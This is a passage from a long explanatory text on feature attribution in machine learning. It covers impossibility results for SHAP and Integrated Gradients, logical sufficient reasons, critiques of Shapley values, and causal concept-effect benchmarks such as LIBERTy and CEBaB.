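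*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) proves a general result about this kind of mismatch. It covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear. Complete here means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's prediction and its average prediction. Linear means that the scores for a weighted sum of two models are the same weighted sum of their scores. SHAP and Integrated Gradients both qualify. Integrated Gradients adds up a model's slopes along a straight path from a reference input to the actual one. The two methods come from different traditions, but Sarpong and Commey point out that many of the conditions behind path methods have direct counterparts in game theory, which makes it less surprising that one theorem can apply to both.

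The set-up is a hypothesis test. The analyst has a yes-or-no question about how the model behaves near an input, such as whether a slightly higher income would raise the probability of "will repay". She can use any rule to turn the attribution scores into an answer. The rule's true positive rate is the chance of answering yes when the truth is yes, and its true negative rate is the chance of answering no when the truth is no. If she ignores the scores and guesses, the two rates always add up to 1. For example, answering yes 70% of the time gives rates of 0.7 and 0.3.

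Three models with income as their only feature show how the scores can fail. Income has five equally common levels, and the applicant is at level 3.

| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

With only one feature, completeness requires the score to be 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20 in all three models. But moving up to level 4 raises the prediction in A, lowers it in B and does nothing in C. Suppose that when the analyst sees a score of 0.20, she concludes with probability q that the move raises the prediction. She is then right about A with probability q and about B with probability 1 − q, so the two probabilities always add up to 1. More data or a better rule won't help, because she sees the same score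 for A and B.

The theorem extends this to many features. For a complete and linear method, no rule can guarantee true positive and true negative rates that add up to more than 1.

The paper's result depends on two main assumptions. First, the class of possible models must be moderately rich, so that a model can change in one region without changing everywhere. Neural networks easily meet this condition, but straight-line models do not. If a bank used only straight-line models, a positive score for an above-average income would prove that the line slopes upwards. Second, the replacement values must extend beyond the neighbourhood in question, so that changes to the model far away can offset changes nearby. The paper covers the version of SHAP that uses marginal replacement and leaves the conditional version to future work.

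This result proves that SHAP can do no better than guessing for some models in the class, but it doesn't establish how often that happens with the models people actually train. The paper's experiments on eight datasets provide some evidence. In plots of the true positive rate against the false positive rate, the curves for SHAP and Integrated Gradients often lie close to the diagonal, where guessing would put them. The paper doesn't give a summary figure for each method, so it is hard to say how large the shortfall was on a typical dataset.

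Its practical advice is to decide exactly what one wants to know and then test the model for that. To find out whether a higher income would help, the analyst changes the income to level 4 and runs the classifier again. This one extra run distinguishes A from B. To find out whether the model is insensitive to income over a range, she needs more runs. These test the behaviour she asked about, although a finite number of them can still miss a jump between two tested values.

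### Whether single removal escapes the theorem

Single removal isn't complete in general, so the theorem as stated doesn't cover it. For "1 OR 1" with a replacement of 0, the effects add up to 0, but completeness requires them to add up to 1. Single removal meets the theorem's other condition if the analyst uses plain differences in the model's output and keeps the same replacement values, because the effects for a weighted sum of two models are then the weighted sum of the effects for each model. If the analyst uses differences in log-odds instead, single removal doesn't meet this condition either.

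Single removal avoids less of the problem than it seems to. When a model has only one feature, removing it by averaging over all income levels gives exactly the Shapley value, so single removal also gives 0.20 for A, B and C. The two methods also agree for any model that adds up separate contributions from independent features, if the analyst uses marginal replacement. In the example with x₁ − x₂², single removal gives −3 in one population and 12 in the other, as Shapley values do. Averaging over replacements hides the direction of a small change whether or not the scores are complete.

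Single removal is more flexible in one respect, because the analyst can choose the replacement to fit her question. If she replaces level 3 with level 4 instead of averaging over all five levels, the removal effect is −0.10 in A, 0.30 in B and 0 in C. This is the direct query recommended by critics of attribution who cite the theorem. The removal effect has the opposite sign to the change in the prediction, so −0.10 in A means that the prediction would rise by 0.10.

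### Replies on behalf of Shapley values

A defender of Shapley values can accept this arithmetic. The score of 0.20 for income is correct for A, B and C, because in each of them the applicant's prediction is 0.20 higher than it would be on average if her income were unknown. The mistake is to read the score as a slope. On this view, the theorem limits what people can infer from the scores but does not show that the scores are wrong. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* points out that, by definition, the scores depend only on the model's outputs for the inputs that removal produces. An analyst who never tests a slightly higher income therefore should not expect the scores to reflect its effect.

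The reply is sound, but it rules out the inference that people want when they use SHAP to advise a refused applicant or to check that a model ignores a feature. It also requires them to know which comparison a score is based on. Sarpong and Commey therefore advise researchers to state whether they use marginal or conditional replacement, since the two define different games with different Shapley values.

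Another defence is that the data are at fault. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are collinear, meaning that they carry much the same information, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete, where "complete" means that it puts every pair of features in order. Suppose a bank's records list both annual and monthly income. One training run may produce a model that relies on the annual column, and another may produce an equally accurate model that relies on the monthly one. A faithful ranking would order the columns differently for each model, so a ranking that stays the same must either misdescribe one model or leave the columns tied.

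The conflict arises for any ranking, so the paper doesn't present it as a criticism of SHAP. The paper proposes averaging the attributions over many models and proves that this is optimal in its setting. A bank could use the average to see which columns its models tend to rely on. The average is less useful to an applicant whom one model refused, because her question is about that model, which may have used only one of the two columns.

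*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024), by researchers who work on logic-based explanations, answers a different complaint with a more radical defence. It accepts that SHAP can give more importance to features with no influence on a prediction than to those with the most, and calls this a problem with SHAP's theoretical foundations, not just its software. But it argues that the fault lies in the characteristic function, the rule u that assigns an output to each set of available features. The same game-theoretic formula can give different scores under different rules, as it gave both 1/2 and 1/8 for "1 OR 1".

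*The Explanation Game* (2025) therefore recommends giving up the existing SHAP scores where rigour matters most, but keeping Shapley values and computing them from a new characteristic function. It rejects proposals to replace Shapley values with other measures of importance because those can also give unsatisfactory results. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) surveys these corrected scores and practical methods for computing them.

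Changing the characteristic function changes which features get credit, but that alone doesn't make a score measure how fast the prediction changes with a feature. The corrected scores would still have to add up to the new function's total, and whether they could show the effect of a slightly higher income would depend on what that function measures.

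## The view that relevance is a matter of logical sufficiency

Suppose a bank refuses an applicant who has a high income and owns her home, but once defaulted on a loan and has no guarantor. Removal effects and Shapley values give each of these facts a score. She could instead ask which of them were enough to guarantee the refusal, whatever else was on her form.

Darwiche and Marquis (2021), in *On Quantifying Literals in Boolean Logic and Its Applications to Explainable AI*, use a classifier simple enough to answer this by hand. It approves a loan when the applicant meets three conditions:

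- She owns a home or has a high income.
- She has never defaulted or has a guarantor.
- She has never defaulted or has a high income.

The default and the missing guarantor together break the second condition, so they guarantee a refusal regardless of her income and housing. Neither is enough alone, because with a guarantor her high income would have got her the loan despite the default, and without the default she would not have needed a guarantor. The pair is a sufficient reason, a set of feature values that guarantees the predicted class but no longer does so if any one of them is dropped. Shih and colleagues introduced the idea in 2018 as a "PI-explanation", and Darwiche and Hirth named it a "sufficient reason" in 2020.

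In symbols, a set X of features is sufficient for the classifier κ's prediction on input v if

for every input x: if xᵢ = vᵢ for all i in X, then κ(x) = κ(v).

A sufficient reason is a set that meets this condition and has no smaller subset that also meets it.

### Relevant, necessary and irrelevant features

In *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations*, Huang, Cooper and colleagues (2022) call a feature relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one sufficient reason, necessary if it belongs to all of them, and irrelevant if it belongs to none.

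A second applicant is like the first but has never defaulted. The bank approves her loan, and there are two sufficient reasons for the approval: no default with home ownership, and no default with a high income. Her clean record is necessary. Her home and income are relevant but not necessary, and her lack of a guarantor is irrelevant. The classifier uses guarantors, and the first applicant was refused a loan because she didn't have one, so "irrelevant" here describes only this prediction, not the whole model.

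Darwiche and Marquis instead call a feature irrelevant to a decision if the remaining features still guarantee that decision. The second applicant's income is irrelevant by this definition, because her home satisfies the first condition without it, but it is relevant by Huang and colleagues' definition. Her home is also irrelevant by Darwiche and Marquis's definition, but her income and home together are not, because the remaining features don't guarantee the decision without both of them. From here on, "relevant" and "irrelevant" are used as Huang and colleagues define them.

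For the truth-table input (0,0,1,0), where single removal gave every feature a score of 0, the sufficient reasons are {A1} and {A2, A3}, one for each way the input fails the rule. A1, A2 and A3 are therefore relevant, A4 is irrelevant, and no feature is necessary.

A contrastive explanation is instead a minimal set of features for which some new values would change the class, with all other features kept the same. The input (0,0,1,0) has two, {A1, A2} and {A1, A3}. These are the same two pairs that had a non-zero joint effect in the pairwise version of prediction difference analysis.

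Each contrastive explanation includes at least one feature from every sufficient reason, because a sufficient reason left intact would guarantee the class. Ignatiev and colleagues proved in 2020 that the explanations of each kind are exactly the minimal sets that include at least one feature from every explanation of the other kind. The same features therefore appear in both kinds, so a feature that could never help to guarantee the class could never help to change it either.

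### Freeing features one at a time

An analyst can find a sufficient reason by fixing every feature at its actual value and then freeing them one at a time. If the predicted class stays the same for all possible values of the features freed so far, she leaves the latest one free. Otherwise she fixes it again.

For (0,0,1,0), she might begin by freeing A1, since the mismatch between A2 and A3 still guarantees class 0. She then can't free A2, because (1,1,1,0) belongs to class 1, or A3, because (1,0,0,0) does too. She can free A4, which leaves {A2, A3} fixed. If she had worked backwards from A4, she would have freed A4, A3 and A2 and ended with {A1}.

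One pass through the features is enough, because a guarantee that holds with some features fixed still holds when more are fixed. If she can't free A2 while A4 is fixed, she can't free it after freeing A4 either. Twenty features therefore take 20 checks, although each check covers every combination of values the freed features could take.

In single removal, by contrast, the analyst puts each feature back before testing the next, so at least one of the two sufficient reasons for (0,0,1,0) always stays intact.

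### What single removal detects

For a classifier that outputs only a class, it is possible to say exactly which features single removal finds. Let the output be 1 if the classifier returns the class it originally predicted and 0 if it returns another. Before removal, the output is 1. After removal, it is the total weight of the replacement values that leave the class unchanged, so

removal effect = total weight of the replacement values that change the class.

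If every possible value of the feature has a positive weight, the effect is zero only when the other features are sufficient to determine the class without it, meaning that no value of the feature can change the class while the others stay as they are.

Huang and colleagues prove that the other features are sufficient together exactly when the removed feature is not necessary. If the other features are sufficient together, the analyst can shrink them to a sufficient reason that lacks the removed feature. Conversely, if some sufficient reason lacks the removed feature, it stays sufficient when the rest of the other features are added. So the removal effect is non-zero exactly when the feature is necessary.

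The truth table bears this out. The last column lists the same features that had non-zero scores under single removal.

| A1, A2, A3 | Predicted class | Sufficient reasons | Necessary features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,0,0 or 1,1,1 | 1 | {A1, A2, A3} | A1, A2, A3 |
| 1,0,1 or 1,1,0 | 0 | {A2, A3} | A2, A3 |
| 0,0,0 or 0,1,1 | 0 | {A1} | A1 |
| 0,0,1 or 0,1,0 | 0 | {A1} and {A2, A3} | none |

The condition about weights matters because an analyst who always replaces a feature with zero, or tries only plausible values, may never try the value that would change the class. A zero effect then no longer proves that the feature is unnecessary, though a non-zero effect still proves that it is necessary.

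Removing one feature at a time therefore misses every feature that is relevant but not necessary. Darwiche and Marquis describe a rule for admitting students that considers an entrance exam, grades, work experience, whether this is a first application and whether the applicant comes from a rich town. An applicant with all five advantages has five sufficient reasons for admission, and no feature is in all of them, so every removal effect is zero. The rich town is in three of the five. One of these consists of the town, good grades and work experience, which would get her in even if she had failed the exam. She did pass, though, and the rule would have admitted her from any town. An auditor checking whether the rule ever rewards wealth would want to know that the town is part of a sufficient reason, but the zero effect is enough to show that wealth did not decide this case.

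Under the formula, the effect on the predicted class can also never be negative, because the output for that class is already 1 and removing a feature can only lower it or leave it unchanged. A feature can count against the predicted class only when the output is graded. The cockatoo's body could count against "cockatoo" only because the network's probability for that class was below 1 and could rise when the body was removed.

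When outputs are graded, the removal effect also doesn't show whether a feature is necessary for a decision. Suppose the bank approves anyone whose probability of repaying is at least 0.5. If other incomes would lower an applicant's probability from 0.80, but never below 0.55, income has a positive removal effect but is not necessary for the approval. Now suppose her probability is 0.70, and three equally common income levels, including her own, would give 0.70, 0.40 and 1.00. The average is 0.70, so the removal effect is zero. Yet income is necessary, because the bank would reject her at the level that gives 0.40.

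### The objection to Shapley values

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) argue in *Explainability is NOT a Game* that Shapley values are not a good way to measure relevance, even though they give credit to features that can replace each other. Their example is a decision tree small enough to check. It has four features, here called B1 to B4, which are each 0 or 1. It returns class 1 when B1 is 0 and exactly one of B2, B3 and B4 is 1.

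The input (0,0,0,0) belongs to class 0, and its only sufficient reason is {B2, B3, B4}. When all three are 0, the class is 0 whatever B1 is, so B1 is irrelevant. But if all inputs are equally likely, B1's Shapley value for class 1 is 0.172, which is larger in absolute terms than the −0.120 that each of the other three features gets.

With every feature hidden, 3 of the 16 possible inputs belong to class 1. Revealing that B1 is 0 leaves eight inputs, including the same three in class 1, so the average rises from 3/16 to 3/8. B1 loses its influence only when it is revealed last. Removing a single feature measures only this last case. It gives B1 an effect of 0 and each of the others an effect of 0.5 for class 0, which agrees with the logical account of which features are relevant.

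Marques-Silva and Huang then went through all 65,534 non-constant rules with four yes/no features. In 61.7% of the rules, at least one of the 16 inputs had an irrelevant feature with a larger Shapley value, ignoring signs, than a relevant one. This happened for about 10% of all inputs. An irrelevant feature had the single largest value in 1.9% of rules and about 0.16% of inputs. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that an irrelevant feature's value can match or exceed all others, ignoring signs, for any number of features from four up. Trained models are not a random sample of all possible rules, so these percentages don't measure how often this would happen with a bank's model.

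The signs of the values can't always separate relevant features from irrelevant ones. Marques-Silva and Huang found that in 11.7% of the rules, an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one with the same sign. One objection to their view is that B1's value is positive for class 1 while the others' are negative, so the signs already show that B1 counted against the class the tree returned. They answer that B1 has no role in making the class 0 or in changing it, but their 11.7% count is a better answer.

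Another reply is that "irrelevant" has a different meaning in the argument than it does for users of Shapley values. Merrick and Taly's *The Explanation Game* (2019), a different paper from the 2025 one with that title, uses the word for a feature that the model's output never depends on. Such a feature always scores 0. Changing B1 changes the class for the input (0,1,0,0), so B1 isn't irrelevant in this sense, and its score reflects the tree's dependence on it.

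Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, anticipate the complaint that the two measures simply differ. They respond with adversarial examples, here meaning changed inputs that get a different class. They prove that a feature belongs to some minimal set of such changes if and only if it is relevant, so B1, which is irrelevant, belongs to none. This result makes the logical definition more intuitive but is hardly independent evidence for it, since a minimal set of changes that alters the class is just a contrastive explanation. They also extend their counterexamples to features with more than two values and classifiers with more than two classes.

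The remaining disagreement is about which question to ask. Someone has good reason to credit B1 if she learns the four values one by one and wants to know how each should shift her expectations, but not if she already has all four and wants to know what guarantees the class. The example shows that an analyst can't use the size of Shapley values to pick out the features that guarantee a prediction, but it doesn't show that the values are wrong as averages.

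*The Explanation Game* (2025) recommends a new characteristic function u, which can prevent such rankings. One function that fits the logical view sets u(S) to 1 if the features in S guarantee the class and to 0 if they don't. An irrelevant feature then always scores 0, because if adding it turned an insufficient set into a sufficient one, the enlarged set would contain a sufficient reason that included the feature, and the feature would be relevant. A relevant feature always scores above 0, because it completes at least one sufficient reason.

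With this function, B1 gets 0 and B2, B3 and B4 get 1/3 each. For (0,0,1,0), A1 gets 2/3 and A2 and A3 get 1/6 each, in the same proportions as their ordinary Shapley values. The repair removes the misleading rankings, but the scores can no longer show that a feature opposes the prediction. Adding a feature never destroys a guarantee, so no score can be negative.

### What the guarantee costs

A guarantee has to hold for every input, and checking this can be slow. If an analyst fixes one of 20 yes/no features, the other 19 can take 524,288 combinations. Researchers avoid trying them all by translating the model into logical formulas and having a solver search for a counterexample, but this can also be slow for large models.

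Finding one sufficient reason is also easier than deciding whether a particular feature belongs to any sufficient reason, because a prediction can have exponentially many. Huang and colleagues show that both necessity and relevance are quick to decide for decision trees. For monotonic classifiers, in which raising a feature's value never lowers the class, necessity is still quick to decide if the classifier is quick to evaluate, but relevance is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. They give a still higher upper bound on complexity for random forests and neural networks. It can therefore be hard for an auditor to show that gender belongs to no sufficient reason for a refusal, since that is a question about relevance.

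The sufficiency test counts unrealistic inputs as much as realistic ones. Suppose a form lists both annual and monthly income, and the classifier approves an applicant who earns £60,000 a year. To test whether the explanation needs the monthly figure, the analyst lets it vary while keeping the other features in the explanation fixed. The test then includes impossible combinations, such as £60,000 a year and £500 a month. If the classifier rejects even one of them, the monthly figure has to stay in the explanation.

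Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, show that ignoring such constraints can also produce many more redundant explanations. They propose three new types that respect constraints and compare explanations by coverage, the set of inputs that each one explains. For example, if being an adult and owning a home are each enough for approval, and only adults can own homes, the explanation about homes is redundant because the one about adulthood covers everyone it covers. An analyst can generate these explanations from all possible inputs or from a sample such as a dataset, but with a sample, the guarantee depends on how well the sample represents the inputs the model will receive.

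Sufficient reasons also leave out features that counted against the decision. The refused applicant's high income appears in no sufficient reason for her refusal, though high income makes approval more likely under this rule. If all 16 possible forms are equally common, the classifier approves half of all applicants and three quarters of those with high incomes. She would learn from a sufficient reason why she was refused, but not that her income had helped her application, or by how much.

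### Reasons that also guarantee confidence

Fixing the features in a sufficient reason guarantees that the predicted class stays the same, but the model's confidence in that class may still change. Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026) measure this in *Beyond Explaining Predictions* by finding the lowest confidence the model could have in the class while those features stay fixed. They tested boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees, on four datasets and explained 200 predictions from each.

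The guarantees were often weak. For one prediction on Adult, a dataset of census records, the model's confidence was 0.98, but the five features in the sufficient reason guaranteed only 0.51. On Spambase, confidence in positive predictions averaged 0.92, but the guaranteed confidence averaged 0.52, barely enough to keep the prediction positive. Reasons for the negative class on the Mushroom dataset guaranteed much more, averaging 0.83 with about three features.

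Chagas and colleagues therefore let the user set a minimum confidence. The algorithm still frees features one at a time, but it leaves a feature free only if the lowest possible confidence stays above the minimum. For the Adult prediction, this gave a reason with six features that guaranteed a confidence of at least 0.89. The new reason dropped occupation and age from the old one and added three other features. On Spambase, the strictest setting raised the average guaranteed confidence for the positive class from 0.52 to 0.89, while the average length of a reason grew from 13.3 to 19.1 of the 57 features. For between 1% and 34% of predictions, depending on the dataset and class, they found a reason that guaranteed a higher confidence with no more features.

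Requiring a minimum confidence brings sufficient reasons closer to removal effects on probabilities. "Confidence of at least 0.90" is a yes-or-no output, so the earlier argument applies, and a feature is necessary for that guarantee exactly when changing it alone could lower the confidence below 0.90. As the minimum rises towards the model's actual confidence, features that were not needed for the class can become necessary. But a feature never becomes necessary if all its other values would raise the confidence, so the method still can't show that a feature counts against the prediction.

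### Sufficient sets of visual concepts

A list of pixels that guarantees the prediction "ship" would mean little to most people. In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) look for sufficient sets of concepts instead. They use CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, to find directions in an image classifier's internal representation that correspond to concepts such as "harbour". They can then erase a concept from the representation and run the rest of the classifier. A set of concepts is sufficient if the classifier still predicts the same class after all the other concepts are erased.

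Earlier work usually erased one concept at a time, which tests only whether that concept is necessary. Testing sets of concepts can also identify concepts that substitute for each other. For some correctly classified images of ships, "harbour" was sufficient by itself for the prediction, as was "forest" for some images of deer.

The guarantee is narrower than the one for table columns. It covers only versions of one image's representation with different concepts erased, not every image that contains a harbour. With 300 concepts there are 2³⁰⁰ versions, too many to test individually, so Canizales and colleagues assume that restoring an erased concept never moves the classifier away from its original prediction. A set can then be tested with one run in which all the other concepts are erased. They report experiments that support the assumption, but it is false if some concept counts against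 the predicted class strongly enough to change the prediction. In that case, a set can pass the test and still not guarantee the prediction when that concept is restored.

A single prediction can have many explanations. For a network that mistook lakes for pasture, one combination of methods found an average of more than 10,000 sufficient sets per image. Short explanations tended to apply to more images, though, and in most of the cases studied, ten or fewer explanations covered every image.

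The results also depend on how the analyst erases a concept. One of the three erasure methods altered the representation even when there was nothing to erase. This changed so many of the VGG19 network's predictions that Canizales and colleagues dropped the method for that network. Some explanations are hard to believe. When CLIP itself was the classifier, one of the most widely applicable explanations for "ship" combined "boat", "wreck" and "sea" with "sausage". The classifier may depend on something that resembles the direction for "sausage", or that direction may not represent sausages well.

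## The view that relevance is the causal effect of a concept

A hospital personnel officer interviews a nurse, and a model predicts from the transcript whether the nurse will experience violence at work. When the interviewer asks about gender, the nurse replies that he is male. Deleting this answer would not remove all the information about his gender, because the interviewer has already called him James, which is usually a man's name.

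Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) generated this transcript for *LIBERTy* with the language model GPT-4o, to help test explanation methods. They made men more likely than women to work in psychiatric or emergency departments, so James's department is also evidence of his gender. If the analyst deletes the department too, she can't tell whether a change in the prediction came from his gender or his department.

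Some concepts also can't be absent in the way a patient's headache can. Every job applicant has an age, and if an application leaves it out, the model may guess it from other details. The analyst can therefore only compare applicants of different ages, such as 43 and 28.

The causal view therefore starts from the process that produced the input. The analyst asks what the transcript would have been like if the nurse had been a woman, and what the model would have predicted from that transcript.

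### Changing a concept in the process

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, turned this question into a measure, the causal concept effect. With the original value first, as in a removal effect, the effect of changing a concept C from c to c′ is

E[f(X) | do(C = c)] − E[f(X) | do(C = c′)].

Here f(X) is the model's output for an input X, and E is the average over inputs the process could produce. The expression do(C = c) means setting the concept to c in the process, instead of selecting inputs that already have that value.

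The version for a single input x is

f(x) − E[f(X) | do(C = c′, ε)],

where ε stands for everything else that went into producing x, such as the chance events in the nurse's career and the interviewer's choice of questions. These stay as they were. If the model gives "physical violence" a probability of 0.60 for James and 0.35 for the version of him who is a woman, being male has an effect of 0.25 on that class.

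Toker and colleagues subtract in the other order, after minus before, and would record this effect as −0.25. Goyal and colleagues subtract the output without a concept from the output with it, so their basic formula has the same sign as a removal effect.

Goyal and colleagues show that changing a concept in an image can give a different result from comparing images that already differ in that concept. They trained a network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones in images where 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical bars were green. With enough training data, the network ignored colour and gave the same answer when they recoloured a bar, so the causal effect of colour was zero. But if there were equally many bars of each kind and the network were always right, it would answer "vertical" for 90% of green bars and 10% of red ones. An analyst who compared the two groups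 would then find a difference of 80 percentage points.

TCAV, a popular method for explaining models through concepts, made this mistake. It finds a direction in the network's activations that separates images with a concept from images without it, then measures how often a small step in that direction would raise the class score. It gave colour a score of 1.0, the highest possible.

### Total effects, direct effects and erasure

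If James had been a woman, he might have worked in a different department. The total effect of gender includes any change in the prediction caused by that difference in department. The direct effect is the change in the prediction when only gender changes and the department and all other concepts stay the same. The department is a mediator here, meaning a concept that passes on an effect. A confounder influences both the concept of interest and the input, and the analyst has to hold it fixed to measure either kind of effect.

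A concept's direct and total effects can differ greatly. In a dataset of job applications that Toker and colleagues also built, gender affects an applicant's quality rating only through concepts such as education and work experience, so it has a total effect on the rating but no direct effect. Checking whether a model treats equally qualified men and women differently requires the direct effect of gender on the model's output. The total effect is how much predictions would shift if applicants' gender, and everything that follows from it, were different.

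Goyal and colleagues assume that an experimenter can change one concept without changing any others. This assumption makes the total and direct effects the same, but it excludes some combinations of concepts, such as mutually exclusive ones. Toker and colleagues let mediators change in response to the concept, so they report total effects.

Erasing a concept can have a different effect from changing it. Suppose a model gives James, a nurse, a 0.60 probability of violence as a man and 0.40 as a woman, and half of all nurses are men. Changing his gender has an effect of 0.20. If the analyst could instead hide his gender perfectly, the model might return the average, 0.50, and the effect would be 0.10. For a concept that can be absent, such as a headache, erasing it can be the same as changing it from present to absent. This isn't true of gender or age, and Toker and colleagues consider erasure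 ill-defined for such concepts.

### How to estimate the effect

An analyst who controls how the images are generated can compute the effect exactly, as Goyal and colleagues did with the bars. Nobody knows the full process that generates ordinary photographs, so the team trained a conditional variational autoencoder, a network that generates images with chosen labels. The network produces two images from the same random starting point, one with the concept and one without, and the analyst compares the classifier's outputs for the pair.

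The generator learns from the same data as the classifier, so it can pick up the same correlations. If bicycles and cars often appear together, it may add a car whenever someone asks for a bicycle. Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that their method probably reduces such confounding without eliminating it.

Matched pairs of texts are harder to generate, so *CausaLM* (Feder, Oved and colleagues, 2021) alters the language model instead. It continues the model's training with two extra tasks. One penalises the model for keeping information that would reveal the concept, and the other rewards it for keeping information about related concepts the analyst wants to preserve. The analyst then compares predictions based on the original and altered models. This method requires no counterfactual texts, but it estimates the effect of erasing the concept, and the second prediction comes from a network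 with different weights.

For the dataset CEBaB, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) asked people to edit short restaurant reviews to change the description of the food, service, ambiance or noise. Comparing a sentiment classifier's outputs for the original and edited review gives an estimate of the concept's effect for that review, which can serve as a standard for judging explanation methods. Many popular methods did no better on this test than looking up another review with the right concept values.

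Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) replaced the annotators with a language model. They named the confounders in the prompt and told it to keep them fixed while changing the target concept. On CEBaB, explanations based on these edits were the most accurate they tested. They also studied matching, which avoids generating new text. To estimate the effect of James's gender, the analyst would search existing transcripts for similar nurses who are women and compare the model's predictions for them with its prediction for James.

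Toker and colleagues argue that people and language models both tend to edit a review as little as possible, so a method may score well on CEBaB partly because it edits the way people do. They built LIBERTy to provide a standard that doesn't depend on anyone's editing habits.

### LIBERTy's structural counterfactuals

LIBERTy begins with equations. For each dataset, Toker and colleagues drew a graph of which concepts influence which, then wrote an equation that sets each concept from its causes and some random noise. They based the graphs loosely on published studies and statistics, but invented the numbers. In the nursing dataset, the equation for the department is

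department = 0.5 × gender + 0.4 × race + 0.4 + noise,

rounded to a whole number between 0 and 3. Men have gender 1 and women 0. A psychiatric department is 2 and an intensive care unit is 1. James's race has the code 0. If his noise term was 0.8, the sum is 1.7, which rounds to 2, and he works in psychiatry.

The program produces the counterfactual by keeping the noise at 0.8 and setting gender to 0. The sum falls to 1.2, so the nurse now works in intensive care. This matches Toker and colleagues' example, in which changing James's gender also moves him from psychiatry to intensive care and leaves his other concepts unchanged.

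Another equation sets the level of violence, where 0 is none, 1 is verbal and 2 is physical:

violence = 0.5 × (gender + department) − 0.2 × (age + race + licence + years of service + seniority) + 0.8 + noise.

James's codes in the second bracket add up to 3. With a noise term of 0.3, the equation gives 2.0 for him and 1.0 for his counterfactual, so the outcome changes from physical to verbal violence. If the counterfactual had kept him in psychiatry, the figure would have been 1.5, so half of the fall is the direct effect of gender and half comes through the department. The equation describes the outcome, though, and a model that predicts violence may have learned a different split.

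GPT-4o turns the concept values into a text, using a persona (a few invented facts about the person) and a template taken from an interview format or a real post. Toker and colleagues generate the counterfactual with the same persona and template. They also set GPT-4o's temperature to zero, so it always chooses the most likely next token, because random choices could produce a completely different story. They call the result a structural counterfactual, since the equations determine what changes.

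There are three datasets:

| Dataset | What the model predicts | Pairs of texts | Average words per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace violence | None, verbal or physical violence | 1,317 | 351 |
| Disease detection | Migraine, sinusitis or influenza | 932 | 311 |
| Job applications | One of three levels of applicant quality | 998 | 313 |

In the disease dataset, the disease causes the symptoms, so changing a symptom changes the text but not the true diagnosis, though it can still change a model's prediction.

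### How large the errors are

Toker and colleagues tested explanations of five models, all from 2024 or earlier. They trained DeBERTa-v3, T5 and Qwen-2.5 on each task, and gave Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o only instructions.

Each explanation received two scores, error distance and order-faithfulness. Error distance compares the estimated effects on the classes with the true ones. It averages the difference in direction, the straight-line distance and the difference in overall size, so a perfect estimate scores 0. If the true effects on three classes are 0.40, −0.10 and −0.30, and a method estimates 0.10, 0.10 and −0.20, the error distance is about 0.31. Order-faithfulness is the share of comparisons between two concept changes in which the explanation correctly shows which has the larger signed effect on a class. A perfect score is 1. Neither score depends on the order of subtraction, as long as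 the analyst uses the same order throughout.

| Method | How it estimates the effect | Error distance | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT Match | Finds similar texts with a model trained on the prediction task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| ConVecs | Finds texts with similar predicted probabilities for all concepts | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Approx | Finds texts whose other predicted concepts are the same, with at most one mismatch | 0.45 | 0.69 |
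| ST Match | Finds similar texts with a general sentence model | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| PT Match | Finds similar texts with a language model not trained on the task | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Generated counterfactuals | Asks Gemini-1.5-Pro to edit the text | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| LEACE | Erases the concept from the model's internal representation | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The figures for LEACE cover only the three trained models on the disease dataset, where a symptom can be absent. LEACE also has the highest error when the comparison is limited to those models and that dataset, where the average error is 0.29 for FT Match and 0.59 for generated counterfactuals.

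Even the best method makes errors about as large as the one in the three-class example. FT Match also has an advantage when it explains the DeBERTa classifier, because it searches with a DeBERTa network trained on the same task. Its error is 0.16 for that classifier, compared with 0.39 for Qwen-2.5 and 0.48 for GPT-4o.

An eighth method, ConceptSHAP, uses Shapley values to rank concepts for a whole dataset. Its order-faithfulness on that task was between 0.33 and 0.45 in the three datasets, while FT Match scored between 0.78 and 0.88. But ConceptSHAP ranks concepts by how much they contribute to a model's predictive performance, so its low scores may partly reflect that it measures something other than causal effect.

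The poor result for generated counterfactuals reverses what Gat and colleagues found on CEBaB. Toker and colleagues attribute it to the language model's predictions of a change's consequences. Gemini had no information indicating that, in this invented world, a male nurse in psychiatry would have worked in intensive care if he had been a woman. Matching methods learn from texts produced by the equations that define this world. The result shows that plausible edits can give the wrong total effect, but it doesn't show that they would estimate direct effects badly, since that doesn't require predicting what else a change would alter.

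Better instructions made little difference. Toker and colleagues tried four prompts on the job applications, and the errors ranged only from 0.54 to 0.59. They say the prompt that named both mediators and confounders was best, and they used it in the main experiments. But in their table, a prompt labelled "Fix All" has a slightly lower error, 0.54 compared with 0.57. The label is misleading, because the prompt as printed allows concepts linked to the target to change.

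The matched texts also show how strongly each model responds to a concept. Toker and colleagues add up the absolute changes in all class probabilities and average the totals over texts. For gender in the violence dataset, the average is 1.19 for DeBERTa and 1.31 for Qwen-2.5, close to the 1.27 that the equations imply for the outcome itself. It is 0.59 for GPT-4o and only 0.23 for Llama-3.1.

They suggest that developers trained the last two models to be less sensitive to demographic concepts. The figures support this only partly. Llama-3.1 responded as weakly to a nurse's department and years of service as it did to demographic concepts. GPT-4o responded more strongly to race in this dataset than any other model, at 0.72, although it was less sensitive than the trained models to gender and age in job applications.

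### Concept scores and edited photographs

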